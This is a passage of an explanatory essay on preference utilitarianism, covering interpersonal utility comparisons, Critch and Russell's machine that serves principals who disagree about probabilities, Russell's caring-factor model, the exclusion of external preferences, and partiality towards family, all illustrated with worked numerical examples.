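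If Harsanyi's assumptions are right, this dispute doesn't affect which policy is best, because people's rankings of gambles fix their utilities and W adds those up. The dispute is over whether the result deserves to be called utilitarian. A preference utilitarian who has always measured strength of preference by gambles can accept Greaves's reply without giving up much. But he should stop claiming that W adds up how much people want things in the everyday sense, because a cautious person and a reckless one might want something equally and still take very different risks to get it.

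### Cinema or beach

Suppose Alice and Bob want to spend a free afternoon together. Alice's utilities are 1,000 for the cinema and 0 for the beach, and Bob's are 0 and 1. (Each cares only about their own enjoyment, since concern for the other would change the figures.) If we add these numbers, the cinema wins by 1,000 to 1. If we first rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, the plans tie. If we instead divide only Alice's by 2,000, the beach wins by 1 to 0.5. Rescaling doesn't change the choices either of them would make, including choices between gambles.

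In an example from Greaves and Lederman, a man's $5 donation buys a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region. It would be absurd to deny that the child can expect to gain far more than the man loses, so the economist Kenneth Arrow went too far when he concluded in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in *Quantifying Inefficiency*). Such comparisons are still difficult for a preference theory, because it starts with a separate ranking for each person, and nothing in the donor's ranking or the child's seems to connect the two. A hedonist could at least look for similarities between their brain states.

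Harsanyi said that anyone who makes impartial, rational choices for a group must act *as if* she had compared people's utilities. If she sends Alice and Bob to the cinema, she treats Alice's gain as at least as large as Bob's. This is true, but it only shows how she has weighed their gains, so it doesn't help her decide how to weigh them.

Running everyone's scale from 0 to 1 gives everyone the same range, which seems fair, but it also gives Bob's preference for the beach the same weight as Alice's for the cinema, even if his is mild and hers is passionate. It also makes the result depend on options that nobody will choose. Suppose we add a museum, which Bob hates and rates at −9 on his original scale, while Alice rates it at 0, the same as the beach. Bob's rescaled utilities are now 0 for the museum, 0.9 for the cinema and 1 for the beach, so the cinema beats the beach by 1.9 to 1 instead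 of tying with it. We could avoid this by setting 0 and 1 at the worst and best lives each person could have, but we would still be assuming that everyone has the same amount to gain from life.

The table compares this method with some others, using invented findings about Alice and Bob.

| How we fix the scale | What we find | Choice | What we have to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run each person's utilities from 0 to 1 | Each gains 1 from their favourite | Tie | Everyone has equally much at stake |
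| Ask what each would pay for their favourite | Alice would pay $10 and Bob $40 | Beach | A dollar matters as much to Bob as to Alice, even if he is richer |
| Count the smallest steps in pleasure that each can notice | Alice gains 12 steps and Bob gains 5 | Cinema | Only pleasure counts, and every step is equal |
| Ask how many people's gains would balance | One gain like Alice's is as good as two like Bob's | Cinema | Adding up gains is the right method |
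| Ask someone with an equal chance of being either | She would choose the cinema | Cinema | Other people in her position would choose the same |

Only the last of these methods tries to get the comparison from preferences alone. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Makena might also have a preference between eating meat as herself, with her own tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with his. Economists and philosophers call these extended preferences. Makena can't possibly become Laurence, but it still makes sense to say that she would rather have been Queen Victoria than Spartacus, even though she can't choose to be either. If she can also rank gambles over such alternatives, we can use her rankings to put everyone's gains on one scale.

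But if Laurence disagreed with her, using his answers would give us a different scale. Harsanyi thought people's extended preferences would ultimately coincide. Greaves and Lederman think ordinary rationality and full information aren't enough to guarantee this. Paul's case, in which the artist and the banker he might become rate the same two lives differently, suggests Greaves and Lederman are right.

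Greaves and Lederman also argue that any theory built on extended preferences must accept one of three unwelcome results: it overrules what people prefer for their own lives, it leaves a huge number of comparisons between people without an answer, or it makes facts about who is better off depend on preferences in a circuitous way that they find deeply unattractive. They conclude that preference theorists should look elsewhere for a common scale.

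But we may not need an exact scale. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, proposes a compromise between precise comparisons and none at all. Even if we know only that Bob's gain from the beach is between a tenth and a half of Alice's gain from the cinema, they should go to the cinema. Rough comparisons also settle the mosquito net case, but they don't settle Anna's, because a modest change in the exchange rate between Leo's units and the stranger's would reverse the result.

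### When people disagree about the weather

Everyone in these examples has agreed about the probabilities. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider what happens when people disagree about them. They imagine a machine acting for two people, its principals, who want a Pareto-optimal plan, meaning one that can't be improved for either of them without making it worse for the other. Each principal judges the plan by their own beliefs.

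Critch and Russell's numbers for sharing a cake of unknown colour can be applied to an afternoon out. Suppose that, on a common scale, Alice gets a utility of 30 from a whole afternoon at the cinema, 20 from half an afternoon and 0 from none. Bob gets the same utilities from the beach. Alice is 90% sure that it will rain, and Bob is 90% sure that it will stay dry. The weather doesn't affect how much either of them enjoys the outing, since Bob is happy to swim in the rain.

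If they split the afternoon, each gets 20. Suppose instead they tell the machine to choose the cinema if it rains and the beach if it doesn't. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by her beliefs, and Bob also expects 27 by his. They both prefer this plan to splitting the afternoon, though it amounts to a bet on the weather.

A machine with fixed weights can't carry out this plan. If Alice's weight is *r* and Bob's is 1 − *r*, the cinema scores 30*r*, the beach scores 30(1 − *r*) and splitting the afternoon scores 20. The machine will always choose the cinema if *r* is above ⅔, the beach if *r* is below ⅓, and splitting the afternoon if *r* is in between. At exactly ⅓ or ⅔ two options tie, so the machine could choose between them based on the weather, but either Alice or Bob would still expect no more than 20.

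The machine can carry out the plan if its weights change with what it observes. It multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that the principal gave to the weather that actually occurred. Suppose both weights start at 0.5 and it rains. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1, so the cinema wins easily. If each repeated their forecast for a second day, treating the two days as independent, and it rained again, the ratio would be 81 to 1. If Alice and Bob had agreed about the weather, the machine would have multiplied both weights by the same number, so their ratio would never have changed, as in Harsanyi's formula with fixed weights.

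In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested such a machine in a simulation of a frozen lake. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and was certain that its moves would always succeed. The other wanted goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of slipping. At first the machine headed for goal 2. Every successful move cut the second principal's relative weight by a fifth, and after eight in a row it had fallen to about 17% of its starting value. The machine then turned towards goal 1. When they put the machine on a lake where it could slip, it slipped on its first move, and the first principal's weight fell permanently to zero.

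These weights work well for settling a bet but poorly for deciding whose preferences matter. After it rains, the machine gives Bob's enjoyment a ninth of the weight it gives Alice's, although he wants to swim as much as before. Whatever the weather, the bet produces a total enjoyment of 30 and splitting the afternoon produces 40, so a utilitarian who weighted them equally would split it.

The bet appeals to both principals only because at least one of them is wrong about the odds. Greaves reports an argument by the economists Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have the final say about their tastes, but their beliefs about the world don't deserve the same deference. If they're right, we shouldn't treat a plan as better just because everyone's conflicting beliefs lead them to prefer it. Harsanyi has a similar reason to ignore the bet, because he counts informed preferences,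 and better information about the weather would change at least one principal's preference.

Critch and Russell instead wanted to make sharing one machine attractive to people, companies and nations that might otherwise race to build rival ones. A plan that looks good to everyone beforehand may help with that. But they also assume that the principals know exactly how they disagree and that neither wants to revise their beliefs any further. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, calls this assumption critical. It is also demanding. If Alice learns that Bob has looked at the same sky and is 90% sure that it will stay dry, she ought to become less sure of rain. If they both end up at 50%, each expects 15 from the bet and 20 from splitting the afternoon, so neither will want to bet.

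## Counting what people want for those they love or hate

When Alice and Bob chose between the cinema and the beach, each cared only about their own enjoyment. Friends usually care about each other's enjoyment too. Counting these preferences changes the sum, as does counting what people's enemies want for them.

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, gives a simple model. Russell, a computer scientist, is asking what a robot should do if it is trying to help two people at once. He divides each person's preferences into those about her intrinsic well-being, such as her own warmth, food and safety, and those about how other people's lives go. (He admits that people dispute whether the two can be separated neatly.) Alice's utility is then:

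*U*(Alice) = *w*(Alice) + *c* × *w*(Bob)

Here *w* is intrinsic well-being and *c* is Alice's caring factor for Bob, the amount her utility rises for each unit he gains. If *c* is positive, she would give up some of her own well-being for his. If it is zero, she is completely selfish, and if it is negative, she wants him to do badly. Bob's caring factor for Alice may be different.

### What love does to the total

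If we add up everyone's utilities, each person's intrinsic well-being counts once in her own utility and again in the utility of each person who cares about her. Her weight in the total is therefore 1 plus the sum of other people's caring factors for her.

Suppose B and C each care about A enough to gain half as much utility as A does, and nobody cares about D. We can help A, who would gain 10, or D, who would gain 18. Helping A raises total utility by 20, because B and C also gain 5 each. Helping D raises it by only 18, because nobody else benefits, so maximizing the total favors A even though D would gain nearly twice as much.

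We could exclude external preferences, meaning preferences about what other people get or do. D then wins by 18 to 10. Or we could give each person one unit of weight to divide among the lives they care about. B cares about his own life and A's in the ratio 1 to 0.5, so he puts two-thirds of his unit on himself and one-third on A. C does the same. With A's own unit, this gives A a weight of 1.67, and D wins by 18 to 16.7.

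| Rule | A's weight | B's and C's weights | D's weight | Total weight | Helping A | Helping D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything | 2 | 1 each | 1 | 5 | 20 | 18 |
| Strike out external preferences | 1 | 1 each | 1 | 4 | 10 | 18 |
| Give each person one unit to divide | 1.67 | 0.67 each | 1 | 4 | 16.7 | 18 |

So far we have assumed that people care only about each other's intrinsic well-being. They might instead care about each other's whole utility, including the part that comes from caring. Suppose Alice and Bob each add half of the other's utility to their own, and Alice's intrinsic well-being rises by 1. Bob's utility then rises by 0.5, which raises Alice's by another 0.25, which raises Bob's by another 0.125, and so on. These increases add up to 2, so Alice's weight is 2, compared with 1.5 if they had cared only about each other's intrinsic well-being. Bob's weight rises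 by the same amount.

In general, each person's weight in such a couple is 1/(1 − *c*). When *c* is 0.9, the weight is 10, and when *c* is 1, the rises add up without limit. When *c* is 1.5, the equations have a solution again, but each person's weight is −2, which would mean that we could help a devoted couple by making them both miserable. Russell mentions this circularity as a reason to question such models, and uses intrinsic well-being instead. That avoids these problems, but it leaves out part of what a mother wants for her son, since she may also want things to go well for the people he loves.

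### What hatred does

Suppose Oskar has three neighbours who hate him, each with a caring factor of −0.5. His weight is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. If someone burns down his shed and his utility falls by 10, each neighbour's utility rises by 5. The total goes up by 5, so on this way of counting we ought to burn down the shed.

Hare replied to the case of the Nazi that no actual Nazi hated Jews intensely enough for his desire to outweigh their suffering. But Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, points out that even weak hatred is enough if enough people share it. If each person's caring factor for Oskar is only −0.01, it takes 101 people to make his weight negative. For the same reason, Chang thinks it isn't enough to discount such preferences. If we counted the hatred at a tenth of its strength, 1,001 people would still make Oskar's weight negative.

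Hare also thought such cases too far-fetched to matter, but Chang gives more ordinary ones. A government might be undecided about restricting immigration because the economic costs and benefits are nearly equal. If it also counts xenophobic preferences, those preferences could decide the outcome.

Most of the trouble probably comes from milder feelings than hatred. Russell points to envy, which is unhappiness at having less than someone else, and what he calls pride, which is happiness at having more. He tells a story he heard from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who met a farmer in Bangladesh after a flood. The farmer had lost his house, his fields, his animals and one of his children, but said he was pretty happy because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

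Suppose Alice cares about Bob with a factor of 0.5, but also has an envy factor and a pride factor of 0.1 each, which apply to the difference between their levels of well-being. Her utility is:

*w*(Alice) + 0.5*w*(Bob) − 0.1[*w*(Bob) − *w*(Alice)] + 0.1[*w*(Alice) − *w*(Bob)] = 1.2*w*(Alice) + 0.3*w*(Bob)

Envy and pride have lowered the weight Alice gives Bob's life from 0.5 to 0.3 and raised the weight she gives her own from 1 to 1.2. If we simply add her utility with these weights to everyone else's, she benefits from being envious.

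It is also hard to remove the envy. Dividing Alice's utility by 1.2 changes none of her choices and gives *w*(Alice) + 0.25*w*(Bob), which is the utility of a woman who has no envy or pride and cares about Bob with a factor of 0.25. To correct Alice's preferences, we would need to know which of these women she is, and we can't tell from her choices between her own good and Bob's. She might tell us, though people don't readily admit to envy. Russell also worries that pride and envy may be essential to self-esteem, so he wants us to think carefully before ignoring them.

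### The charge of double counting

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought utilitarians should ignore external preferences altogether. Chang quotes his example of a white applicant to a law school that excludes black people. The applicant may have a personal preference for segregation, because it improves his chances of a place, and an external one, because he has contempt for black people. According to Dworkin, counting the external preference is "a form of double counting", because black applicants then lose out both to their competitors' wish for a place and to the prejudices of people who don't want one.

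The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out external preferences is *under*counting, since it denies equal concern to the people who hold them. Chang thinks Dworkin's phrase "double counting" begs the question, because counting a preference looks like double counting only if we have already decided that it shouldn't count. Dworkin later said he had meant the phrase only to summarise his argument.

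The four-person example shows what is right in each complaint. When we count everything, B puts 1.5 units into the total and D puts in only 1, so not everybody counts for one. When we strike out external preferences, everything D cares about gets full weight, but B's concern for A gets none. Giving each person one unit to divide avoids both problems. But if A stood to gain 11 instead of 10, A would win even under that rule, by 18.3 to 18. People's chances would still depend on how much affection others have for them, which was Dworkin's real objection.

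The economist Yew-Kwang Ng also thinks that counting every preference involves double counting. In *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, Ng (1999) imagines a selfish person and a second person who cares about the first with a factor of 0.5. One policy gives them well-being levels of 2 and 7, and another gives them 6 and 2.

| Policy | Total well-being | First person's utility | Second person's utility | Total utility |
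|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 7 | 9 | 2 | 7 + 1 = 8 | 10 |
| 6 and 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 11 |

The second policy has the higher total utility only because we counted the second person's concern for the first. But she prefers the first policy, by 8 to 5, even with that concern included. We have used her kindness as a reason to give her less than she wanted, to benefit someone who isn't kind to her.

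Russell considers a similar case, in which Alice is selfish and Bob cares about her. He says that maximising the total will typically leave Bob with less intrinsic well-being than Alice. He also says that Bob would be at peace with this and would resist any transfer from Alice to himself, but that is usually false in Russell's own model. Suppose they share thirteen loaves, each person's well-being is the square root of the number of loaves they get, and Bob's caring factor is 0.5. The total is highest when Alice gets nine loaves and Bob gets four, which gives Bob a utility of 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. An equal split would give him about 3.8. If Bob could choose the split, he would give Alice 2.6 loaves and keep the rest.

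This is because, at the best division, moving a crumb from Alice to Bob leaves the total practically unchanged. Alice is selfish, so she loses from the move, and Bob must therefore gain. Russell asks anyone who finds Bob's attitude unrealistic to suppose that Alice is Bob's newborn daughter. If his caring factor for her is 2, the total is highest when he gets only 1.3 loaves. He would refuse an equal split, but he would rather have 2.6 loaves than 1.3.

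### Which preferences to strike out

Harsanyi at first wanted to remove only hostile preferences. In the 1977 paper that Sen and Williams reprint, he says that we must exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they survive full information and careful thought. He argues that our duties to other people rest on general goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige me to help him hurt another out of spite. Harsanyi still counts the spiteful person as a member of the moral community, but excludes the hostile part of his personality.

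This deals with Oskar's neighbours. But Harsanyi admits in a footnote that he has no general test for which interests are legitimate. The German philosopher Leonard Nelson had proposed counting only legitimate interests but gave no clear criterion for them, and Harsanyi thought finding one would be a major step forward.

Removing ill will does nothing for D, who has no enemies. It also doesn't help in a case Chang describes, where a white man takes some pleasure in the success of black people but more in the success of other whites, because he identifies with them more readily. Suppose a town has 100 white residents like this and 10 black residents. White residents care 0.3 times as much about each other white resident as about themselves, and 0.1 times as much about each black resident. If the black residents care only about themselves, a white resident has a weight of 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7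 and a black resident has a weight of 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11. Nobody in this town wishes anyone ill, yet a white resident's gain counts nearly three times as much as a black resident's.

By 1988 Harsanyi agreed with Dworkin that utilitarians should exclude all external preferences, including kind ones. It is harder to explain why they should. In his later work, Dworkin argued that a Nazi's preference that Jews get less competes with utilitarianism. Utilitarians believe everyone's preferences should count equally, so they must think the Nazi's view that Jews should get less is false, and can't consistently treat it as one more preference to satisfy.

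Chang finds several problems with this argument. The argument would also exclude the preferences of people who accept Rawls's theory of justice, which is hardly comparable to Nazism. And someone can think a theory false and, without contradiction, count the preferences of people who believe it. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) adds that even if the Nazi's preference won, it would win on utilitarian grounds, which would undermine his claim that his own theory was true. Still, as Chang says, it would be awkward for utilitarians to sacrifice people's own interests to a theory that utilitarians reject, merely because it was popular. The argument also gives no reason to exclude the white residents' sympathies, because sympathy isn't a theory.

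Chang therefore excludes external preferences on the more general ground that they are incompatible with equal concern for everyone. He draws on the philosopher Robert Goodin, who called the removal of such preferences "laundering". (The essay of that name is a chapter of *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*.) On Goodin's view, deciding to make social choices by adding up preferences already limits the kinds of preference we can add, so we needn't appeal to an outside standard of what people ought to want.

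Whether this works depends on why we wanted to add up preferences. Eric Rakowski objected that a utilitarian who ignores external preferences abandons the idea behind the theory, at least if that idea is Harsanyi's observer, who has an equal chance of being anyone. The observer might turn out to be B and want A to do well, so it seems she should take this into account. Chang replies that we can start instead from an impartial observer committed to equal concern for everybody. That is a good starting point, but Harsanyi's argument for adding up preferences doesn't lead to it. Someone who began with preference autonomy may also wonder why a person's wants are the final test of her own good but count for nothing when she wants something for a friend.

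### Where laundering goes too far

Dworkin also wanted to exclude preferences about one's own life that depend on external ones, such as an ascetic's wish to consume little so that others can have more. Chang thinks this is a mistake. Environmentalists recycle on principle, and if we therefore gave no weight to what they get out of it, we would have a reason to discourage them from recycling. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell make a similar point about an opera singer who wouldn't sing for the money alone, but sings because she enjoys pleasing an audience. If we ignored that pleasure, we might conclude that she shouldn't perform.

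Chang would count all preferences about how to live one's own life, whatever moral or political views lie behind them, but not attempts to impose those views on others. Sen and Williams describe a man who doesn't want to read a certain book, and wants even more strongly that a certain woman not read it. Under Chang's rule, we count his wish to avoid the book, even if he has moral reasons for it, but not his wish that she avoid it.

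Critics of Dworkin have complained that this line can be difficult to draw. Suppose someone objects to pornography on public display. If he doesn't want to encounter it on his way to work, that is a preference about his own life, and Chang would count it. If he doesn't want his neighbours to look at it in private, that preference is external. Many people who object to pornography have both preferences, and a vote won't show how much of their objection comes from each.

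Ignoring people's concern for others creates a more serious problem when everyone agrees. Suppose some money could give either 10 units of benefit to a father or 8 to his daughter, and he gives her benefit twice the weight of his own. He would rather she had the money, by 16 to 10, and so would she. But if we ignore his concern for her in order to treat them equally, the money goes to him, by 10 to 8, against both their wishes.

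Chang responds by giving unanimity priority. If everyone affected prefers one outcome, that outcome is better, and we exclude external preferences only when people's preferences conflict. Nobody in the family would object if the father gave his share away. The exception is sensible, but it makes the theory less tidy than a plain sum. Chang concedes that his formulas violate some conditions that theorists often impose on social choices, but he considers those conditions too strict.

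### Grief is a loss to the griever

It would be heartless to ignore a mother's suffering over the loss of her child on the grounds that it comes from an external preference. Ng distinguishes two effects that economists often treat as one. The "minding effect" occurs when what happens to someone else makes you happy or unhappy. The "concerning effect" occurs when you prefer that things go well for someone even if this does nothing for your own happiness. Ng wants to count the minding effect, because it makes your own life go better or worse, and ignore the concerning effect, because the other person's well-being is already in the total.

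He gives the example of drawing lots to decide which of two people has to die. They are alike except that one has no close friends and the other has many relatives who love her. Most people would hope that the second survives. Suppose each would lose 40 units by dying, and five relatives would each lose 6 through grief. The total loss is 40 if the first person dies and 70 if the second does, with nothing counted twice.

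Some economists have told Ng that there is no concerning effect, because people who help others always do it for the good feeling it gives them. In reply, he imagines that the Devil gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons. The first will make you blissfully happy and send everyone else to hell. The second will make you very slightly less happy and give everyone else a pleasant life. You will forget the choice immediately, so guilt can't reduce your happiness. Ng would press the second button without hesitation and thinks most people would too, which would mean that they care about something besides their own feelings.

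A simple test for separating the two effects is to suppose that the person never finds out. If a woman's son dies abroad and the news never reaches her, she has an unsatisfied preference but no grief. Anna's concern for Leo added 3 to his side of the sum, so we need to know how much of it was relief from worry. If it was 1, Leo has 4 + 1 = 5 and the stranger's operation wins with 6. If it was all 3, Leo wins with 7. (This assumes that nobody is worrying about the stranger.)

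If grief and worry count, having friends is still an advantage. If helping A would spare B and C 5 units of worry each, the total for helping A is again 20, and D loses. This is easier to accept than the original result, because B and C would otherwise suffer, and their suffering matters as much as anyone's.

But people can also suffer because of their prejudices. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority who find it very disagreeable just to know that a certain minority is living among them. If we count a mother's grief because it makes her life worse, it seems we should count their discomfort too. Oskar's neighbours may likewise get pleasure from the loss of his shed. If that pleasure is worth 5 to each of them, burning the shed down raises the total again, even though we have excluded every external preference.

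Some utilitarians accept this. J. J. C. Smart thought that no pleasure is bad in itself, and that sadists repel us because in practice they always do harm. Williams suggested that a utilitarian could instead ignore any pain people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. Harsanyi's argument from goodwill seems to extend to feelings too, since goodwill towards Oskar's neighbours doesn't oblige anybody to let them enjoy his misfortune. But then whether we counted a feeling would depend on where it came from. Chang accepts that a theory that does this with preferences is no longer utilitarian in Sen's sense.

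### One unit of weight each

Giving everyone a fixed amount of weight to divide doesn't require us to ignore anything, and it handles the case of the father and his daughter without a special rule. He puts two-thirds of his unit on her, which gives her a total weight of 1.67 and leaves him 0.33. She therefore wins by 13.3 (8 × 1.67) to 3.3 (10 × 0.33).

But it can disadvantage kind people even more than counting everything does. With thirteen loaves and a caring factor of 0.5, Bob gives a third of his unit to Alice, while Alice keeps all of hers. Alice's weight is then 1.33 and Bob's is 0.67, so she gets 10.4 loaves instead of the nine she would get if everything counted. Sobel objects that any theory penalises altruistic people and rewards those with narrower concerns if it treats everything a person wants as part of her well-being and then promotes that well-being.

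His autonomy principle does better, because Bob can decide how to divide his unit knowing that Alice already has one of her own. If he keeps his whole unit, they get 6.5 loaves each, which he prefers to anything he could get by giving some of it away. If Alice were his daughter and his caring factor were 2, he would give her a third of his unit and be left with 2.6 loaves, which is exactly what he wants. We don't need to decide in either case whether his concern for her is part of his own good.

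But people can use this freedom at the expense of outsiders. B and C have nothing of their own at stake in the choice between A and D, so they could each put their whole unit on A, who would then win by 30 to 18. If they had divided their units in proportion to how much they care, as before, D would have won. We could make people divide their weight just once, for all decisions, so that any weight B gives A is no longer available when his own interests are at stake. But then Bob would have to decide how much weight to give Alice before he knew what either of them would need.

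A fixed budget doesn't stop hatred from counting either. If three of Oskar's neighbours each use a third of a unit against him, his weight falls to zero, and a fourth neighbour doing the same makes it negative. We would have to add a rule that people may give their weight to others but may not use it against them, which is Harsanyi's exclusion of malice in another form.

Even with that rule, the outcome depends on who has family. If Anna can put her whole unit on Leo for this decision, his treatment scores 4 × 2 = 8 and beats the stranger's 6. If the stranger's mother does the same for her son, his operation scores 12 and he gets the money, but if she is dead, Leo gets it.

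## Favouring one's own family and friends

William Godwin, an English philosopher writing in the 1790s, thought that nobody should get extra help for being my mother or my friend. In *Principles of Society*, part of his *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice*, he imagines a fire at the palace of Archbishop Fénelon, who has just had the idea for *Telemachus*, a book that will cure thousands of readers of some error or vice. We can save either Fénelon or his valet. Godwin would save Fénelon even if the valet were his own father or brother, and he asks what "magic" there is in the word "my" that could change the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) gives a harsher version, in which the servant is a chambermaid who is also my mother.

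A preference utilitarian would accept only part of Godwin's reasoning. Godwin thinks Fénelon's life is worth more partly because Fénelon has higher faculties than the valet. But if the valet wants to live just as much, his wish counts equally under preference utilitarianism, which then favours saving Fénelon only because of his readers' preferences. A preference utilitarian would still agree with Godwin that the word "my" makes no difference, since the theory's formula has no place for it.

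Bernard Williams described a case that makes this attitude look strange. As Um recounts in *Solving the Puzzle of Partiality*, a man on a pier sees his wife and a stranger drowning and can save only one of them. If he stops to consider general utility or moral principles, then for Williams he has one thought too many. It should be enough that she is his wife. The criticism applies to people who would save the stranger, and also to a husband who works out that utilitarianism allows him to save his wife and then does so.

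Partiality means giving someone's interests extra weight because of a special relationship, such as parenthood, friendship or a promise. In *The Ethics of Partiality*, Lange distinguishes partiality that morality permits from partiality that it requires. Perhaps I may give my old friend two units of happiness when I could have given a stranger five, though it wouldn't be wrong to help the stranger instead. But a mother might be required to risk her life to save her own child from a river, though not to save someone else's. Most people believe in both kinds. A utilitarianism that simply adds up preferences includes neither, because it requires us always to do whatever satisfies preferences best.

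### Ten for the child, twelve for the stranger

The philosopher Michael Smith gives a less dramatic example in *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*. A man called Bloggs can give $100 to his child or to a stranger, who would benefit slightly more from it. Bloggs knows this, and knows that his choice will have no other effects, but he gives the money to his child. Smith says we learn only that Bloggs cares more about his child than about strangers, which makes him much like the rest of us.

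Suppose the child would gain 10 and the stranger 12, so that an impartial sum favours the stranger. The case is awkward for utilitarians because the difference is small. Nearly everyone agrees that Bloggs should help the stranger if the stranger is starving and the child wants a toy. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, must prefer a stranger to a friend whenever the stranger would gain even one unit more, unless the choice has bad effects later.

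A preference utilitarian might also count Bloggs's own preference. If he wants his child to have the money, and that preference has strength 3, the child's total rises to 13, against the stranger's 12. But the stranger may have a parent who cares just as much. The stranger's total would then be 15, and Bloggs should give the money to the stranger after all. As with the caring factors in Anna's case, a parent's love gives the child an advantage only if nobody cares as much about the stranger.

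Bloggs believes he has a reason to help his child that a passer-by lacks. Counting his preference doesn't give him such a reason, even when the total favours helping his child. If his preference adds 3 to the value of helping his child, it does so whoever is holding the $100, so a passer-by with money to give away would have the same reason to give it to Bloggs's child.

### Knowing whom one is helping

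A different argument, from Jackson's (1991) *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, is that we should do what is likely to have good results, and that we can predict the results of our actions better when they affect a small group of people we know well. Suppose Bloggs has a 0.9 chance of choosing something that helps his child, but only a 0.6 chance of doing the same for the stranger. The expected gains are 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the child and 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 for the stranger, so an impartial person in Bloggs's position would help the child.

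This is a good explanation of why we buy presents for people we know. But if help for the stranger is equally likely to succeed, his expected gain is again larger, 10.8 to 9, and a 0.75 chance of success is enough to make the two equal. A charity that has spent years treating one disease may well know more about its patients' needs than Bloggs knows about his teenager's. The argument also fails when the stranger has much more to gain. If he would gain 100, even a 0.6 chance of helping him is worth 60. In Smith's version Bloggs is certain of the results, so his knowledge of his child makes no difference.

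Godwin himself allowed some favouring of benefactors and family. He says it will often be right to prefer our own benefactors, because we have better evidence of their merits than of other people's. He also saw some truth in the argument that people should ordinarily provide for their own families first, because each person needs somebody to turn to as long as society leaves provision for individuals to chance. But he wanted us to admit this argument only "with great caution".

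Robert Goodin developed the idea that special duties are a way of sharing out general ones. As *The Special Obligations Objection* explains his view, every child needs care, and we do better by assigning each child to particular adults than by having everyone meddle in every child's upbringing. A parent should look after their own child for roughly the same reason that a lifeguard should watch her own stretch of beach. If nobody is looking after some children, such as orphans or refugees, the arrangement has failed and the rest of us have to put it right.

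Henry Sidgwick gave further reasons why utilitarians can approve of family feeling. People expect help from those close to them, so it hurts more when they don't get it. If we stifled our natural affections, he thought, we would be left with "a very feeble counterpoise to self-love". We learn to care about people in general by first caring about a few of them. This is a guess about psychology, but it seems reasonable.

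All these arguments make Bloggs's reason to help his child depend on something else, such as his knowledge, the division of labour or people's expectations. Without such a factor, they give him no reason to favour the child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls such obligations only derivatively special. Smith's example deliberately excludes these factors, and most people still don't think Bloggs does anything wrong.

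### A good father who does the wrong thing

Perhaps utilitarians should judge Bloggs's character rather than each of his choices. Suppose he faces fifty choices like this one while his child is growing up. Always putting the child first lowers the total by 2 each time, or 100 altogether. But if the security of having a father like that is worth 300 to the child, Bloggs's partiality produces a net gain of 200. He can't provide that security and also make an exception whenever a stranger would gain more, because he would then be a different kind of father.

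Hare's theory of two levels of moral thinking allows for this. At the everyday level, we follow fairly simple principles and the feelings that come with them, because we rarely have the time or information to add up everyone's preferences, and we are tempted to cheat in our own favour. At the critical level, when we can think calmly and know the facts, we count everyone's preferences equally to decide which everyday principles to adopt. "Look after your own children first" could easily be one of them. Bloggs would then follow that principle without adding up everyone's preferences each time he has $100 to spare.

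Railton was worried about alienation, by which he meant being cut off from one's own affections because one sees them only as a means to the general good. In 1984 he described a "sophisticated consequentialist", who still thinks the best life is the one that does the most good, but deliberately develops the attachments that friendship and love require. Someone who reasoned like a consequentialist all the time couldn't form loving relationships, and so would miss much of what makes life good, for himself and for others. The sophisticated consequentialist values his dispositions partly for the good they do, so he would have a reason to change them if they did more harm than good.

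The critics reply that both theories get the motive wrong. Um describes an example by the philosopher Michael Stocker in which a friend visits you in hospital. You would expect her to have come because you are her friend, and you would be disappointed to hear that she came to promote general happiness. Hare can say that she needn't think about general happiness during the visit, but he still uses it to explain why she ought to have come.

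How serious this is depends on how we distinguish a motive from a justification. If Williams means only that the husband shouldn't stop to calculate while his wife is drowning, Hare and Railton agree with him. If he means that nobody should ever ask whether devotion to one's wife is good for people in general, he is asking for too much. A father might wonder whether his devotion to his children is fair to orphans without being a worse father for it. Sen and Williams raise a more practical difficulty about who is supposed to know the utilitarian justification. If Bloggs knows that his love is a useful disposition, the knowledge may spoil the love, but if only a few theorists know it, the arrangement depends on keeping most people ignorant of it.

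In Brogaard's (2023) version of the drowning case, in *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love*, the husband follows Kant. He checks that everyone could adopt the maxim of saving one's own wife before a stranger, saves her, and tells her why. She is far from happy, because she thinks he had a duty to save her, not just permission. Brogaard considers the reply that Kant's test identifies our general duties and isn't meant to be applied in every emergency. This would spare the husband the extra thought, much as Hare's two levels do, but it wouldn't satisfy the wife, who wants him to save her because they are married.

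The two-level view also has an uncomfortable implication about the act itself. *The Special Obligations Objection* describes someone who can save either her own child or five others. According to utilitarianism, she should save the five, yet the best attitude for a parent to have is a love that will lead her to save her own child. Parfit called this "blameless wrongdoing", a wrong act that comes from a motive we have good reason to encourage.

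The philosopher Richard Arneson finds no contradiction in this, and he is right, because it can make sense to acquire a disposition that will sometimes lead us to do the wrong thing. When five lives are at stake, many people might accept that the parent acted wrongly, and feel that the act was both terrible and forgivable. But when Bloggs buys his child a better birthday present and the total drops by 2, "wrongdoing" is a very odd word for it. A utilitarian can soften the verdict by saying that acts are better or worse rather than simply right or wrong, and that Bloggs's act was slightly worse than the alternative, but this will not convince people who think it wasn't worse at all.

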